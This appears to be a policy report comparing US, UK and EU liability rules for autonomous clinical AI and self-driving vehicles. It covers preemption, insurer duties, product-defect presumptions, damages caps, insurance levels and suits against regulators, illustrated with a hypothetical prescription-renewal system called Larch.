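The Supreme Court had reached a different result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), where it let Lora Lohr's claims over a failed pacemaker go ahead. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker's wiring as substantially equivalent to devices already on sale, but had not required a particular design. Reviewers spent an average of 20 hours on this kind of application, compared with 1,200 for full approval. LexPlug's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* attributes the different results to this difference between the two routes.

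FDA Law Blog counted 96% of the devices on the FDA's AI list as having taken the same route as the device in Lohr, so their makers remain open to most claims under state law. The clearance may not help them much as evidence either. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to keep a pelvic mesh product's clearance from the jury because it revealed little about whether the product was safe.

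A third route, called De Novo, is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. LumineticsCore, the eye-screening software, used this route in 2018. The FDA usually sets "special controls" for these devices, such as particular tests or warnings, which later devices of the same type must also meet. If the controls are specific enough, a court could decide that they override some state-law claims. An appeals court ruled this way in 1997 on tampon warnings, whose content the FDA had prescribed. Makers of unsupervised systems may therefore have protection from some claims, but they can't count on it.

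An approval register like those described earlier would involve a closer review than most AI devices now get. Companies would probably argue that they deserved Riegel's protection in return. A state register couldn't provide that protection, because it comes from a federal law. But a state could limit claims under its own law, as the model Clinical AI Services Act would.

### In Britain the insurer pays first

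In Britain, if a vehicle listed under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable to anyone who is hurt, including the person in the driving seat. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. After paying, the insurer can claim the money back from anyone else who is liable to the injured person, such as the carmaker.

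The insurer's duty has some limits:

- It pays less if the injured person was partly to blame.
- It owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it shouldn't have.
- Its policy can exclude injuries to an insured person who made forbidden changes to the software, or who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

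In the last case, the insurer must still pay the pedestrian, but it can then recover the money from the insured person as far as the policy allows. This protects strangers, who cannot know whether a car's owner has ignored updates.

None of this applies to a vehicle that isn't on the list, and Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) reported in February that the government had not published the list. Unless the minister lists the model, a pedestrian hit by a pilot taxi in London would have to show that someone was at fault, and would probably need an engineer's help to do so.

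In the UK, new vehicle authorisations will replace the list once the relevant part of the Automated Vehicles Act is in force. A car will then count as driving itself whenever an authorised feature is engaged. The definition doesn't mention the places where the feature is approved for use, so the insurer would apparently still have to pay for an accident if the car was driving itself outside them. That is the right result for the pedestrian, who can't tell where the car is approved to drive itself.

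Someone still has to establish that the feature was engaged. Kennedys (2024), a law firm, quotes the government's view that insurers will need data from the vehicle to verify where it was, whether it was driving itself and who in the supply chain was at fault. The insurer may want to sue the company that holds the data, so a regulator should make prompt access for insurers a condition of the listing.

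### When the person in the driving seat is immune

The insurer's duty concerns compensation. A separate part of the UK's 2024 Act, also not yet in force, covers criminal law. Under that part, the user-in-charge commits no offence if the car runs a red light while an authorised feature is driving.

The immunity covers only the way the car drives. The law otherwise treats the user-in-charge as the driver, so someone who is drunk or uninsured is still breaking the law. There are also four exceptions to the immunity:

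- **The time to take over has run out.** The user answers for what happens next, unless the offence results from the car breaching certain requirements of its authorisation.
- **The user walks away from a badly parked car.** They can be fined even if the car chose the space.
- **The car enters a toll road without paying.**
- **Someone has tampered with the car.** The user loses the immunity if the car drives itself outside its approved setting because they deliberately interfered with its equipment, or knew that someone else had.

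A user keeps the immunity if the car leaves the approved setting by itself. Someone who relies on an authorisation that the minister has suspended also keeps it if they couldn't reasonably have known about the suspension. In court, the user has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, and that proof depends on the car's data.

The protection after a suspension covers only the user's criminal liability. The amendments to the 2018 Act contain no matching rule for the insurer, so an insurer might argue that its automatic duty to pay ends when the authorisation is suspended. A pedestrian is even less likely than the user to have heard about the suspension. The government should close this gap before the new register opens.

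### The EU's new product liability rules

An approval counts much less in a maker's favor under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive covers products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Makers must pay for the harm their defective products cause, even if they weren't careless.

Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or on a supplier's servers. If prescription software fails because of a defect in another company's language model, the patient can sue both companies, and each can be liable for the full amount. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

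A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That could be impossible for a patient who has never seen the software's code, so a court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to hand over evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
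- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if they would be excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof difficult, and explains that claimants don't have to describe how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

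A register entry could help patients here by giving them an official record of the limit the software broke, for example if renewal software limited to patients under 75 accepts someone aged 80. If the limit is a mandatory safety requirement, showing that the software broke it may be enough for the presumption.

### Approval is a weak defence in the EU

A company can escape liability if it proves that complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, but this defence is narrow. If a regulator ordered the developer of Larch, the hypothetical prescription software, to use a risk threshold that turned out to be too high, the developer could rely on the defence. The defence would fail if the developer had chosen the threshold and the regulator had only approved it, because the developer could have chosen a lower one.

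Under the old rules, a company could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It can still do this in some cases, but not when the defect comes from software updates under its control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive doesn't require companies to issue updates, but it makes them liable for injuries that result if they don't. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person negligently failed to install an available update.

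A company has another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the company controlled the product. Member states can drop this defence for some products. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often can't explain why a model made a particular mistake. But a court would ask whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and thorough testing might have revealed it even if nobody understood the cause.

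Many countries may miss the deadline for putting the directive into national law. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 states had published drafts and the other 12 had not. In a country that is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

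The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, wants the European Commission to clarify the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*. At a meeting it held in March 2026, business leaders and lawyers warned that different national versions could increase litigation. They have some reason to worry, because Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had proposed wording that might make the presumption for difficult cases easier to obtain.

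The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. If hiring software wrongly rejects someone, or an AI agent freezes their bank account, they would have to rely on other laws.

The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new legislation. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the AI Act mostly sets duties for companies and penalties for breaking them, so it is a poor substitute for rules on compensation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*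 (Jahangir, 2026) also raises the problem of harm that occurs during testing, before a product is on sale, which the new product rules don't cover either.

### Making developers pay more as autonomy grows

Eric Bressman and colleagues, who proposed licensing clinical AI the way states license doctors, suggested that developers should bear more of the liability as their systems become more autonomous. This makes sense because liability should fall on whoever can prevent the mistake. A doctor who approves every prescription renewal can catch a bad one. If no doctor reviews the renewals, only the developer, and perhaps the clinic that set up the software, can prevent the harm.

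The principle is harder to apply when several companies build a system. The register can help by naming one responsible entity, which would pay the patient and then recover money from the others, as British motor insurers do.

Vaidya reported in October 2026 that provider groups had asked the FDA to hold makers responsible for generative AI devices. The groups are right that makers should be responsible for flaws in the product, since a small clinic can't examine a language model. But clinics should remain responsible for their own decisions, such as switching off an age limit or ignoring a recall. The FDA also can't settle liability alone, because state courts decide most malpractice claims.

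### The damages cap in the model Act

The Cicero Institute's model Act caps the non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, that a company with a provisional licence can owe. Each state would set the amount. The Act doesn't cap economic damages, such as medical bills and lost wages. A company qualifies for the cap only if it substantially complies with the Act and its rules on informed consent, and it loses the cap if it was grossly negligent, reckless or guilty of wilful misconduct.

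Suppose a retired patient suffers a severe injury that costs $200,000 in medical care and would justify $800,000 for pain and disability. With a $250,000 cap on the award for pain and disability, which California used for medical malpractice from 1975 until 2022, the patient would receive $450,000 instead of $1 million. A patient with a high salary would lose a smaller share, because the cap doesn't affect lost earnings. Retired people, children and others with little income to lose therefore lose the largest share of their compensation.

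The case for the cap is that insurers can't easily price a new kind of risk, and a few large verdicts could drive useful services out of a state with too few doctors. But the cap applies during the period when the state knows least about the software. Fully autonomous services must tell patients that their damages may be limited, but this warning is fair only if patients have another way to get care, which they may not in a town with no doctor.

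The model Act would also change the kind of claim patients bring. The company would count as a healthcare provider, so its care would have to meet the standard of a reasonable and prudent human professional. Patients suing over medical care usually have to prove carelessness, which isn't always necessary in a suit over a defective product. A state that adopts the Act should specify whether patients can still bring a product claim against the developer, because the Act doesn't.

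The EU directive bans caps on claims it covers, whether a contract or a national law imposes them. An EU country that wanted to encourage early trials would have to find another way, such as paying part of a company's insurance premium.

### How much insurance to require

The right to sue is worth little if the company has no money. The model Act's example of malpractice cover is limited to $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. That might be enough for one doctor, whose mistakes usually harm one patient at a time, but not for software that many clinics share.

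Larch handles 400 renewals a day. If an update caused a serious injury in one of every 1,000 renewals and nobody noticed for 30 days, it would injure about 12 patients. At $1 million each, their claims would come to $12 million, four times the total cover. The Act's minimum bond of $50,000 would barely help. Under the Act, the state must consider the number of patients, so a regulator could require cover for the worst month it thinks plausible. The regulator should raise the amount whenever it allows the company to treat more people.

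Some injuries appear only after a company has closed. The model Act therefore requires "tail coverage", which pays claims made after a policy ends. This coverage must last one year longer than the state's time limit on malpractice claims. The rule is worth copying for any register, because AI companies are often young and may close before anyone files a claim.

The EU directive doesn't require makers to carry insurance. If the liable companies are insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a special fund, preferably not with public money. A regulator could build such a fund by charging every listed company a small fee for each use of its system. A fee of $2 per renewal would raise about $290,000 a year from Larch, so many companies would have to contribute before the fund could cover a disaster like this one.

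### Whether people can sue the regulator

An injured patient may also blame the officials who approved the software. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. Two Supreme Court cases show which decisions this exception covers.

In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), families of people killed in an aircraft fire argued that federal officials should have inspected the plane more thoroughly before certifying it. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because officials had discretion to rely on spot checks. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving required test data. The Court let the case continue because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory step.

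A regulator that chose to check 5% of a company's cases would probably be safe from a lawsuit, even if 10% would have been wiser. It would be more exposed to one if its rules required results from 3,000 cases and it approved the software with results from only 2,000. This gives regulators a reason to keep their rules vague, and legislators a reason to write the most important tests into the law. States have their own rules on when people can sue them.

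English courts are reluctant to make regulators pay compensation. In *Philcox v Civil Aviation Authority* (1995), the Court of Appeal ruled that the authority owed no duty to an aircraft owner who blamed it for certifying his plane. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the same court held that an inspector who had certified a home-built plane did owe a duty to an injured passenger. Unlike the owner in *Philcox*, the passenger was not responsible for maintaining the plane. People can ask a court to overturn an unlawful approval, but that seldom brings compensation.

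Outside laboratories may be easier to sue than the regulator. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that EU law allowed national courts to decide whether a certifier was liable, and a French appeals court later found TÜV negligent. A regulator that uses outside laboratories should check that they have insurance.

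### One injury under five sets of rules

Suppose Larch renews a blood-pressure drug for a woman whose recent blood test showed dangerously high potassium, and no doctor sees the renewal. The drug raises her potassium further, and her heart stops. She survives with brain damage.

The case has three versions. In the first, the woman is 60 and Larch is on the register for patients aged 18 to 74. In the second, she is 80 and the clinic has switched off the age check. In the third, the software isn't on the register, although the law requires it to be. The British row replaces her with a pedestrian and Larch with a self-driving car, because the British rules cover only vehicles.

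| Rules | Listed and within its limits | Listed but outside its limits | Unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, full premarket approval | Most claims against the developer fail | Most still fail, so she is likelier to sue the clinic | She can sue the developer |
| US, cleared as equivalent | She can sue the developer | She can sue, but the developer will blame the clinic | She can sue the developer |
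| Model Act, provisional licence | Economic damages in full; the rest capped | The same, unless the company was not in substantial compliance | No cap, and the state can fine the company |
| EU directive | The developer pays if the software was defective; approval is little help to it | The developer may still pay if it should have foreseen the misuse | The court will probably presume a defect |
| Britain, for vehicles | The insurer pays, and the user commits no driving offence | The insurer apparently still pays; the user keeps the immunity unless there was tampering | The pedestrian must show fault, and the person in the driving seat is an ordinary driver |

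Under American law, injured patients are least able to get compensation when the FDA has checked the software most thoroughly. This is defensible only if the checks prevent enough injuries to outweigh the lost compensation, and even then a patient with brain damage has to pay for care.

In the EU, the clinic's mistake wouldn't reduce what a liable developer owes the woman, though the developer could try to recover some of the money from the clinic under national law. The developer therefore has good reason to build the age limit so that a clinic can't switch it off. In the American cases, the developer gains less from doing this because the clinic may end up paying.

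### Whether a shield discourages repairs

A company that finds a fault after approval has to decide whether to pay to fix it. Suppose the fault injures two patients a month, each with losses like the retired patient's above, and a repair costs $3.6 million, including new tests and lost business.

| Liability | Monthly cost of leaving the fault | Time until the repair pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
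| Full | $2 million | 1.8 months |
| Non-economic damages capped at $250,000 | $900,000 | 4 months |
| Complete shield | Nothing | Never |

Even without a shield, liability is a weaker incentive than these figures indicate, because they are calculated as if every injured patient sues and wins. If only one in four did, the repair would take about seven months to pay for itself with full liability and 16 months with the cap.

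Companies have other reasons to act. The FDA can withdraw its approval if a device no longer meets the standard, and according to the Department of Justice's brief, makers must report new studies that they know about or reasonably should know about. Hospitals may stop buying a product with a bad reputation. But these pressures depend on someone outside the company learning of the fault, and companies don't always disclose bad news. Cruise, for example, gave federal investigators an incomplete report.

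The majority in Riegel gave a serious argument for the shield. A jury sees the patient a device injured but not those it saved, so it may punish a design that does more good than harm. A maker can also face conflicting orders if a jury condemns a design that the FDA won't let it change quickly. This second argument is weaker for AI software with a pre-agreed change plan, because its maker can release many fixes without a new application.

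There is little direct evidence that the shield delays repairs. Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis defibrillator wires in 2007 because they could fracture and give patients needless shocks. Courts dismissed many of the lawsuits because of Riegel, although Medtronic agreed in 2010 to pay $268 million to settle claims. The Supreme Court decided Riegel after the recall, so this case doesn't show whether the company would have acted sooner without the shield.

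A legislature that wants to offer some protection could limit it to risks that the company disclosed and the regulator examined. If the regulator knew that Larch would miss one dangerous drug interaction in 20,000 and approved it anyway, there is a case for paying patients harmed by those misses from a fund instead of letting them sue. The company would get no protection for faults that it hid or introduced in a later update. In the United States, Congress would probably have to write this rule for medical devices, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that patients can't sue a maker under state law for deceiving the FDA.

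The protection should also end soon after the company learns of a fault, or would have learned of it by doing the monitoring its listing requires. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could keep its protection by not looking for faults. The model Act's exception for reckless behaviour has the same weakness. If Larch's nightly tests would have revealed a fault on 1 March but the developer skipped them, the developer would be treated as having known on 1 March.
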